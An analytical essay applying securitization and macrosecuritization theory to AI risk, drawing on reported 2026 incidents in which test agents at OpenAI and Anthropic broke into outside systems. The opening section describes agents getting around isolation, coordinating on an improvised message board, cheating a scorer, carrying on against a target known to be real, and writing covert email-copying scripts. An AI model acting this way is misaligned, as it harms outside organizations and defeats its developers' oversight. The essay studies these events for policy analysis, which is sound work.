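# Securitization theory and AI risk after an outbreak of rogue AI agents

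## What a rogue AI outbreak is and which government bodies could respond

Securitization theory, which the Copenhagen School of international relations developed in the 1990s, explains how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival and so take it out of ordinary politics. Scholars have applied the theory to migration, epidemics and climate change, and AI agents are a newer candidate. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. During 2026, agents under test at two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organizations' computers, including those of a government agency. As of early December 2026, nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of such agents at large, so the year's incidents are only a partial test of how governments would treat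 one.

### Rogue agents and outbreaks

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals through actions nobody authorized, outside its operator's control. An outbreak is many rogue agents running and persisting on computers their developers do not control. An agent can be rogue without malice or a goal of its own, as when it breaks into a hospital's network to finish an assigned spreadsheet.

Persistence is the hardest condition for an outbreak to meet. An agent's decisions come from its model, which has to run on a computer. While the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can stop the agents by shutting the model down, however many outside computers they have entered. For an outbreak, the agents would need a copy of the model on other hardware, or some other supply of computing that the developer cannot cut off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of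 something similar in a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast from the head of a company that builds such systems, and nobody has yet observed such an event.

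Human misuse of AI is different from a rogue AI outbreak. When a criminal tells an AI system to break into a bank and it does so, the system has done what its operator wanted, and the police have a person to look for. In its technical report on the July attack described below, OpenAI warned that human attackers may adopt collectives of autonomous agents. If someone released such a collective on purpose, the case would be misuse for as long as that person controlled the agents, but they could later lose control.

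A contained laboratory failure, by contrast, has no effect beyond the developer's own systems. OpenAI disclosed a close example on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" much more loosely, for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August. A single disobedient agent can meet the panel's definition, so the count is a poor guide to how near an outbreak is.

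### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, came closest to a rogue AI outbreak. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with a smaller part played by its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions.

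OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Only a minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, but of the 533 active on it when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

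Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. OpenAI reported that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer through a form of cheating, but they assumed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported.

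According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also put some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Then, up to 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

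The evidence here is limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope, agreed with them on the questions and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the rogue agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The head counts seem reliable as orders of magnitude because they come from a large log of messages. The account of motive seems less certain because it relies on a vast amount of AI-written reasoning, most of which was analyzed by other AI agents.

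OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. Three organizations were breached, the earliest in April. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were also told that they had no internet access, which was false because Anthropic and its testing contractor had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

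The three models did different things with the mistake:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model then used to go further in.
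- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. The company was assessing itself, and its judgement fits the first case badly, because a bad set-up alone does not explain why a model continues after identifying its victim as real. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Hindustan Times reported that an early version of Opus 4.6 had read a user's personal information on a third party's system.

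The Australian case involved a single agent rather than a swarm. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government that it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent may also have reached systems at three other Australian bodies, but the government had not confirmed this when TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) appeared.

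OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in caused as much anger in Canberra as the break-in itself. The company had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon.

### How far these fall short of an outbreak

None of these incidents was an outbreak, because the laboratories were running the agents and could stop them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI halted the tests behind the attack and began removing what the agents had left in its systems. OpenAI says it ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and it shut down one overlooked version of a related model four days later. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts, and reported that no model had copied itself elsewhere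 in any of its incidents. OpenAI found no sign that the agent in the Medicare case had set up continuing access.

Still, being able to stop an agent is of little use to a developer that doesn't know it needs stopping. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run that was already using the company's package server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after an outage, but the tests resumed on 7 July and OpenAI did not halt them until 20 July. The Medicare break-in went undiscovered for almost two months, and Anthropic's earliest case for about three. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. That seems a fair description of the days up to 20 July, but the loss of control ended when people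 at OpenAI acted. In an outbreak, no such action by the developer would be enough.

Officials can also make the opposite error and see rogue agents where there are none. In November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a technology contact believed superintelligence might be responsible. He added that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reported more ordinary causes for three of them: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

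### The government bodies

Eight bodies come up repeatedly in the debate over who should respond. Under their ordinary mandates, only the European Commission's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission have binding powers over AI developers, either as AI developers or as businesses. This count excludes the new authority that some agencies gained in 2026.

Three of these bodies belong to American defence and intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director of National Intelligence leads and coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and advises the president. The Pentagon, the US defence department, runs the armed forces and their cyber operations, and the NSA is part of it. The Pentagon can enforce its contracts with an AI developer, as any large customer can,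 but it does not regulate the industry.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but it mostly advises private companies, including AI developers, and coordinates with them.

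The other four are safety regulators in a broad sense of the term: civilian bodies that test AI developers, set standards for them or enforce rules on them, with or without binding powers. Two have none:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
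- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, studies and tests advanced models, again with access that developers grant by choice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. It can compel a company to hand over documents, take it to court and place it under an enforceable order. These powers cover most businesses, including AI developers, and are aimed at unfair or deceptive conduct. Developers do not need a licence from the FTC to train or test a model.

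The AI Office has the more specific remit of supervising general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic build, under the European Union's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk and restrict a model's sale in the Union. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set the start of these powers for August 2026, which was just after the attack on Hugging Face.

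A list of mandates does not show which agency will hear first about an incident. In Australia, the agency that runs Medicare told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, about the breach on 15 September, according to TechRadar. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of it about four days later, according to Information Age's timeline. The most likely reason is that the breach looked like an ordinary hack, which officials would report to the cybersecurity agency.

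Which government body handles an event depends a good deal on what officials take it to be, and the incidents of 2026 have already been described in several ways. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that the Australian government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a criminal offence, which would be a matter for police and the courts. Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding with a contractor describes an accident, for which the usual remedy is an inquiry and better procedures. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to the way it had trained them, which resembles a product defect and would normally fall to a regulator. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, and Amodei wrote of a swarm that could seize the internet. Such language brings in the defence and intelligence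 agencies, and perhaps powers that no ordinary mandate contains. What changes when a government calls such an event a threat to survival instead of a crime, an accident or a product defect?

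## How an issue becomes a security issue in the Copenhagen School's account

A government that calls an event a threat to survival claims a right to act outside the usual rules. Whether it gets that right depends on who accepts the claim. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed this idea at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. The theory's two founding texts are Wæver's chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which grew out of a 1989 working paper, and *Security* (1998), a book Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde. In the chapter, elites have most of the power to create a security issue, while in the book an audience ultimately decides whether something becomes one. Much of the later argument about the theory comes from this difference.

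### The dispute over widening security

During the Cold War, security studies was mainly about states and military force, and by the 1980s many scholars found this too narrow. *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies* (1996) distinguishes two of their demands. Some wanted to broaden the list of threats to include economic trouble, environmental damage, human rights and migration. Others wanted to deepen the field by studying the security of individuals or the whole globe as well as that of states. Traditionalists wanted the field to stay focused on military force.

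Wæver thought that the wideners shared too many of the traditionalists' assumptions. Both sides assumed that security exists independently of what anyone says about it, and that more of it is always better. The wideners simply wanted more things to count as security issues. One of his examples is Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg's scheme, which tied security to the four human needs of survival, development, freedom and identity. Each of these can be harmed in countless ways, so nearly everything becomes a security problem and the word stops distinguishing one problem from another. The word "security" also keeps its old associations with defence and the state, so anyone who calls pollution a security problem invites the state to treat it somewhat like an enemy.

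He proposed instead to keep the traditional meaning of security and ask what was distinctive about it. He defined a security problem as one that could destroy a state's capacity to govern itself and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions". A conquered country can no longer settle its own debates about schools and taxes, so the threat of conquest comes before all of them. Such threats usually came from armies, but economic or political pressure could in principle have the same effect. The field could therefore include new kinds of threat and still have a distinct subject.

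Wæver was more cautious about adding new things to protect. In 1995 he wrote that the concept of security refers to the state, and the only other thing he included was society, which survives by keeping its identity as a state survives by keeping its sovereignty. The 1998 book goes further, covering five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), each of which can have a different referent object, the thing said to be threatened. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, mentions an industry, a religious community and even a single local species as possible referent objects. The planet's climate is another, so the framework allows claims on behalf of something much larger than a state.

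This approach let scholars study security claims in any sector by observing who made them, on whose behalf, to which audience and with what effect, without first settling which problems are really security problems.

### From ordinary politics to emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a spectrum. Governments leave non-politicized issues alone, and the public does not argue about them. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so a government has to make decisions or spend money on it, following normal procedures and facing normal disagreement. People treat a securitized issue as so urgent and grave that the response no longer has to follow those procedures. Issues can move in both directions along the spectrum. The behaviour of AI agents under test was non-politicized while only engineers cared about it, and politicized once the European Union had given its AI Office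 powers over developers.

Securitization begins with a speaker, whom the theorists call the securitizing actor. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, give the 1998 list of candidates, which includes governments, political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The speaker makes a securitizing move by naming a referent object that has a legitimate claim to survive and saying that something is about to destroy it unless someone takes extraordinary measures. The speaker addresses this move to an audience, meaning the people whose acceptance would make those measures legitimate. The audience may be the general public, a parliament, a cabinet or a group of generals.

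Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin to explain what the speaker is doing. Some sentences do something in the world as well as describing it, as when a person gets married by saying "I do". Wæver argues that an official who says "security" likewise moves an issue into a special category and "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

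Calling a problem a security issue is risky because it turns the problem into a test of the speaker's authority, which the speaker may fail. Wæver notes that small states often avoid describing an inconvenience as a security problem when they could do nothing about it, as Finland did with the Soviet Union. A government with no means of removing rogue agents from foreign servers might keep quiet for the same reason.

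Success is more likely under what the theorists call facilitating conditions. E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* summarizes these from the work of the political scientist Michael Williams. The speaker has to describe a threat to survival and propose emergency action. The speaker also needs standing, since people do not believe everyone equally about danger. Finally, the speaker has to be able to point to features of the situation that support the claim. For example, it is easier to argue that an invasion is coming when there are tanks at the border.

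Public statements about rogue agents in 2026 met these conditions unevenly. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, had standing when he raised superintelligence as a possible cause of the November outages, but he proposed no emergency action and could point only to failures that mostly had ordinary causes. Dario Amodei's botnet warning came closer to the right form, and he could point to the July attack on Hugging Face. But the damage he forecast, though enormous, would not end any state, and he holds no public office.

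### The test of success

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the 1998 book's test that an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". According to a longer passage, there is enough acceptance when somebody's argument that an existential threat exists has managed to "gain enough resonance" to create a platform for legitimizing emergency measures, or other steps that would have been impossible before. An argument that has not yet gained this much resonance is only a securitizing move.

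Read literally, this test requires that an audience accept the threat and that this acceptance make legitimate a course of action that was not legitimate before. It does not require anyone to carry out an emergency measure. Buzan and Wæver kept to this in a later definition from 2003, quoted in Stritzel (2007), in which treating something as an existential threat serves to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

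Rita Floyd's *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* instead reads the theory as counting securitization as successful only when a government adopts extraordinary measures. She objects that governments often respond to what they regard as security threats with ordinary policies, and that scholars, rather than the officials who practise security, have set the criterion of success. In her later work on the ethics of securitization, summarized in *Symposium introduction*, she uses the word for more than a speech and its acceptance, because she thinks the moral question is most pressing when governments do things that reasonable people would normally find unacceptable.

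The choice between these readings can reverse a verdict on AI. Suppose a president persuades Congress that rogue agents could destroy the country's ability to govern itself, and Congress accepts that he may seize private data centres without a court order, but he never seizes one. By the 1998 test, rogue AI was securitized when Congress accepted the argument, but on the reading that requires adopted measures, it was not. If an intelligence agency instead seizes the servers secretly, the measure is extraordinary, but it fails the 1998 test unless some smaller audience, such as a closed committee or a secret court, accepted the case for it. If a government talks constantly of national survival but then passes a law on model testing after a normal debate, the issue remains politicized rather than securitized on either reading.

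The literal reading is closer to the text but harder to apply, because acceptance has to be inferred from votes, polls and the absence of protest, whereas measures are recorded in orders and budgets. An adopted measure is good evidence, but not proof, that some audience accepted the case for it, and the lack of a measure proves very little. It therefore makes sense, for the events of 2026, to ask separately what audiences accepted and what governments did.

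Wæver's main example of failure is the collapse of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades they had treated unwanted change as a threat to the survival of the system, which allowed them to use whatever force they needed. When a crisis came, the party sacrificed the old leader, a new one called for the restoration of order, and the elite rallied behind him. In 1989 nobody wanted to call for order. Wæver calls this a failed speech act and locates the failure within the ruling elite, which no longer believed in its own right to rule. The public had withheld its approval for much longer without bringing the system down, so the audience that decides whether a securitizing claim succeeds can be small.

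### Why a real threat can still be a constructed security issue

How dangerous something is and whether people treat it as a security issue are separate questions. Some critics in mainstream security studies complain, according to Critical Legal Thinking, that the Copenhagen School does not take threats to national security seriously enough. This is understandable, since a theory in which officials create security issues by speaking can sound like one in which they make the dangers up. Critical Legal Thinking compares road accidents with terrorism. The deaths are equally real, but accidents kill far more people each year and societies put up with them, whereas since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

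Wæver advised against calling environmental damage a security issue, though he did not doubt the damage. He worried that the label tends to bring a particular kind of answer, which he summed up as "Threat, defense, and often state-centered solutions". He quoted Buzan's suggestion that it might be better to make producers and consumers count environmental costs in their accounts than to give the state emergency powers. Wæver also accepted that words are no substitute for means, since a country needs enough military strength to resist a foreign army that crosses its border.

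So someone can believe rogue AI agents are extremely dangerous and still think a security framing is the wrong way to deal with them. Someone can also think the danger is small and expect governments to securitize it anyway. The theory does not help measure the danger, which requires evidence about the agents themselves, such as the message logs that Wijk and colleagues examined after the July attack. This makes the theory less useful to anyone who has to decide what to do, though Wæver never set out to provide such a measure.

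### Disputes over the audience and the power of words

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, made the most influential corrections to the theory in a 2005 article. Baele and Thomson describe three corrections. First, Balzacq gave the audience a more active part than it had in the original account, where a speaker makes a claim and the audience accepts or rejects it. Second, the context of a claim affects how people receive it. A warning about AI agents that sounded far-fetched in a quiet year may sound plausible a week after a break-in. Third, power relations affect who is listened to. Balzacq called securitization a "situated interactive activity", and in a later definition he included the metaphors, analogies, images and emotions that a speaker uses to influence listeners' existing feelings and beliefs.

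The 1998 book also left it unclear how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite several scholars who make this criticism, and note that Wæver himself agreed that the term "audience" needed a better definition. One proposal is to treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and it is hard to say how large a change would be enough.

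There may also be several audiences. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. An argument about rogue agents that persuades television viewers might fail with computer scientists, who would want to see the logs. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka accept that audiences vary but recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that gives the speaker, or some other authority, the power to act. They cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support, but he obtained Parliament's formal support, and the invasion went ahead.

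This fix is useful, and it fits Wæver's account of 1989 quite well. But if scholars may choose the audience after the event, they can find one that approved of almost any government action. The test is informative only if they can say beforehand whose refusal would have stopped the action.

A more basic disagreement is about whether words alone can make something a security issue. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act), from the effect on listeners, such as fear or belief (the perlocutionary act). When Wæver wrote that "the utterance itself is the act", he treated security as an illocutionary act. The 1998 requirement that an audience accept the claim looks perlocutionary, because whether listeners are convinced depends on much besides the speech. Stritzel concludes that the theory has two largely independent centres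 of gravity, the performative power of words and the social process of persuasion. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report McDonald's argument that the Copenhagen School will probably have to play down one of these elements to keep the other. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald also finds the framework too narrow in its focus on dominant speakers, the moment when they intervene and the naming of threats.

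Vuori sides with Wæver, arguing that the illocutionary reading can take context seriously without becoming an account of social causes, if scholars study how security speech changes the situation in which people then act. This reading also keeps responsibility with those who speak. The public can hold a minister to account for declaring an emergency, whether or not her listeners were already frightened. In his 2011 article *Politics, Security, Theory*, Wæver proposed first clarifying what kind of theory securitization theory is and then specifying where causal mechanisms belong in the analysis.

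Both sides seem to be right about different stages. An official in the right post changes something just by speaking, because other officials have to respond and the press has to report it. But a president cannot make Congress grant a power by announcing that it is necessary. The critics' case is strong against the boldest statements of 1995, such as the claim that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". It is weaker against the 1998 test, which already makes success depend on other people.

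Some scholars think the focus on speeches misses too much. Lene Hansen points to women threatened with honour killing. Speaking up may itself endanger them, so their insecurity never becomes a public claim. Others study routine practices, such as linking security databases to civilian ones, which can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic announcement.

### One outbreak described in four ways

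A hypothetical case shows how the parts of the theory fit together. Several thousand copies of a model are running on servers rented from cloud companies in a dozen countries. They pay the rent by fraud, mostly with false invoices and cloned voices. No person directs them, and the developer cannot shut them down because the machines belong to other companies. Officials and experts might describe these facts in the following ways. The lead agencies listed are inferred from their ordinary mandates in the United States and Europe.

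| Description | Speaker | Referent object, or what is at stake | Audience | Measures sought | Likely lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A federal prosecutor | The victims' money | Judges, banks and foreign police | Warrants, frozen accounts, seizure of servers by court order | The FBI, the US federal investigative police |
| Product defect | A consumer regulator | Customers and others whom the product harms | Courts, legislators and the developer | Fines, withdrawal of the model, orders to improve security | The Federal Trade Commission, or the AI Office in the European Union |
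| Attack on the nation | The president | The state and its capacity to govern | Congress, the public and allied governments | Disabling servers abroad without consent, taking over data centres, secrecy | The Pentagon, with the NSA |
| Threat to humanity | Leading scientists or several heads of government | Humanity | Other governments, above all those with large AI industries | A joint shutdown of data centres, a halt to training, inspections across borders | None has the mandate, so national agencies would probably act together |

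If officials treat the outbreak as a crime or a product defect, it remains politicized. Something valuable is at stake, but it is not a referent object in the theory's sense, because nobody claims that its survival justifies breaking the rules. Both descriptions have practical limits. The police would have victims and a money trail but nobody to arrest. A regulator could punish the developer and make its next model safer, but that would do little about the copies already running. A speaker might well turn to a stronger description out of frustration with these limits rather than a wish for more power.

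A few thousand fraudulent agents are a nuisance to a large state but do not threaten its survival. To call the outbreak an attack on the nation, the president would have to argue from what the agents might become, for instance by claiming that their number doubles every month or that they could move from invoice fraud to attacks on power stations. If officials treated this prospect as a long-term risk to manage through precaution, rather than as an enemy to defeat, scholars would call it riskification.

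The president would also need something like an enemy. Wæver, following Buzan, observes that environmental threats are generally unintentional and so fall outside "the realm of will". Security has traditionally meant a contest between opponents who want different things. Rogue agents fit neither category neatly, because no state sent them, but they choose targets and move when defenders block them. Fighting them would therefore feel much more like facing an opponent than cleaning up a river does. A speaker could strengthen this impression by suggesting that a foreign government was behind them.

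Two warnings that Wæver quotes from the environmental debate also apply here. Richard Moss wrote that a state reacting to organized violence from outside empowers its military and intelligence institutions to repel the threat. Daniel Deudney warned about thinking in terms of "us" and "them", which, Wæver adds, can draw attention away from a country's own part in a problem. Here, that would include the role of the company that trained the model and let copies of it get out. A product-defect inquiry would focus mainly on that company, but in a national emergency the company might become the government's chief technical adviser.

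The success of the president's move would depend on how Congress and the other audiences responded. If Congress responded to the claim of war by voting more money for the FBI's fraud investigators, it would be treating the issue as a crime. If it accepted that the armed forces could disable servers in friendly countries without those countries' permission, the issue would be securitized by the 1998 test, even if a software fix removed the agents before anyone gave the order. If the president convinced the public but Congress refused, the president would have moral support without formal support, the reverse of Blair's position in 2003.

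If its audience accepted the claim that the agents threaten humanity, that would be a case of macrosecuritization. Scientists may have the standing to make the claim, but they can't seize servers or deploy troops. The audience would be mainly governments, and there is no world legislature whose vote would show that they had accepted the claim. Each government would have to accept it separately and then send its own agencies to act on it.

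## Whether rogue AI is presented as a threat to the nation or to humanity

In the hypothetical outbreak, a president and a group of scientists could ask for opposite measures against the same fraudulent agents. A president who believes the agents threaten the United States has a reason to keep American findings about them from China, and perhaps to build stronger agents for defence. Scientists who believe the agents threaten humanity would want Chinese engineers to see those findings the same day. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that great powers fail to deal with dangers that could kill everyone when they treat them as threats to the nation. His argument relies on macrosecuritization, an addition to the Copenhagen School's theory that covers securitization where the referent object is larger than a state, up to all of humanity.

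### Claims on behalf of more than one state

The Copenhagen School originally expected most security politics to take place between states or similar groups. Such groups easily see one another as threats, whereas anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver suggested that the theory had neglected security politics above the level of the single state.

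They had in mind claims so dominant that smaller security claims fall into line beneath them. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), gives the Cold War as an example. The struggle between the two camps overrode many other security concerns, including those of Asian states with quarrels of their own. Buzan and Wæver's other candidates are the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror that the United States led after 2001. Claims of this sort always appeal to something universal, in one of four ways:

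- An inclusive claim defends a way of life that its believers think best for everyone, as Christians and Marxists do.
- An exclusive claim asserts the superior rights of one group, as the Nazis did.
- An existing-order claim defends international institutions, such as state sovereignty, against those who would undermine them.
- A physical-threat claim concerns the survival of humanity or the planet, for instance in a nuclear war or a pandemic.

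A warning that rogue agents could wipe out humanity is a physical-threat claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which calls for the free world to build superintelligence before China does, is closer to an inclusive claim. Both invoke something larger than a state, but Aschenbrenner treats another part of humanity as the enemy. Each side in the Cold War also had a very large referent object, and together they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. For rogue AI, whether the group a speaker claims to protect includes the rival therefore matters more than how large the group is.

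Claims on behalf of humanity also have much weaker legal backing. Most countries have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency. Vuori notes that when an international body declares a climate emergency, it mostly recognizes that the threat exists and is serious, and no official automatically gains a power. A claim that succeeds in some countries may also not succeed everywhere. After 2001 the United States won support for its war on terror from allies, competitors and even some enemies. In Indonesia, however, the new framing worked less well than the Cold War one had, although its promoters again adapted it to local traditions.

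Climate change may be the nearest precedent for AI, because it is also a global danger without an obvious enemy. According to Vuori, it was long "macropoliticized" rather than macrosecuritized. Speakers described the threat in increasingly apocalyptic terms but mostly proposed measures within regular politics.

### Sears's thesis

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, just after completing his doctoral thesis. He was there for a conference, and the day before he died he presented a paper on why states fail to securitize threats to humanity. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on an online forum, reproduces the abstracts of his thesis and several of his papers.

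He asked why states do not find the will and resources to remove dangers that could end civilization or the human species. No world body has the authority and means to protect humanity, so he thought the outcome depended on the great powers. He had earlier defined a great power, unusually, as a state whose own capabilities could destroy humanity. He measured eight leading states against this standard for nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States met it. If he was right, the most important audience for a claim about rogue AI is three governments that each help create such dangers.

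Sears argued that two accounts of security compete within these governments. One treats the technology as a threat to humanity's survival, which gives rivals a reason to restrain themselves together. The other treats the rival as a threat to the state's survival, which gives each side a reason to get stronger. Great powers can agree when the first account prevails, but they fail when fear of what he called "the Other" outweighs fear of an existential threat. He named three conditions that help decide which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, which domestic groups have the most influence over the government, and what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

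Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope through extraordinary action, but does not bring about "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

One of the thesis's three main case studies covers the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted this, and some wanted a world government. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs afterwards. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for control and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according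 to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum summary of a recent article that builds on Sears. All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The war had just overturned the distribution of power, the officials who wanted to keep the bomb outmanoeuvred the scientists, and the leaders distrusted each other.

The outcome was better in Sears's case study of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers 1968 to 1972. The same two rivals joined other states in banning the development and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons. His third case is AI from 2014 onwards. Warnings that advanced AI might threaten humanity competed with a view of AI as a source of national supremacy, and the national view was more influential when he finished his study.

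He also looked more briefly at seven other cases: nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. He treated four of the ten as at least partial successes, because the great powers came close enough to agreeing on a common danger to act on it. These are the Biological Weapons Convention and the following three:

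- The ozone hole, where governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.
- Nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Scientists took it to both superpowers in the 1980s, and by the end of that decade the two had begun to cut their arsenals.
- Nuclear non-proliferation, where the great powers agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of the bomb but kept their own.

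### How well the argument holds up

Part of Sears's conclusion, that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger, is true by definition because he counts a case as a failure only if states did too little to reduce the danger. His claim that a national security framing causes the failure is empirical, and the cases have to support it separately.

His definition also mixes the audience's acceptance of a claim with the results of what governments then do, while the 1998 test keeps them apart. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret programme to make such weapons, so much of the danger remained despite the great powers' consensus on paper. The ozone case poses a different problem, because it looks at least as much like a success of normal politics as like the acceptance of an emergency. Governments negotiated a treaty, parliaments ratified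 it, and companies changed their products under ordinary regulation.

The ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and the same few states decided most of the outcomes. The successes also tended to require little sacrifice. Biological weapons are hard to aim, and countries with nuclear weapons had little military need for them. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The atomic bomb, in contrast, was the most valuable weapon any country had in 1946. Governments that expect wealth and military advantage from AI are more likely to treat it as they treated the bomb than as they treated those gases.

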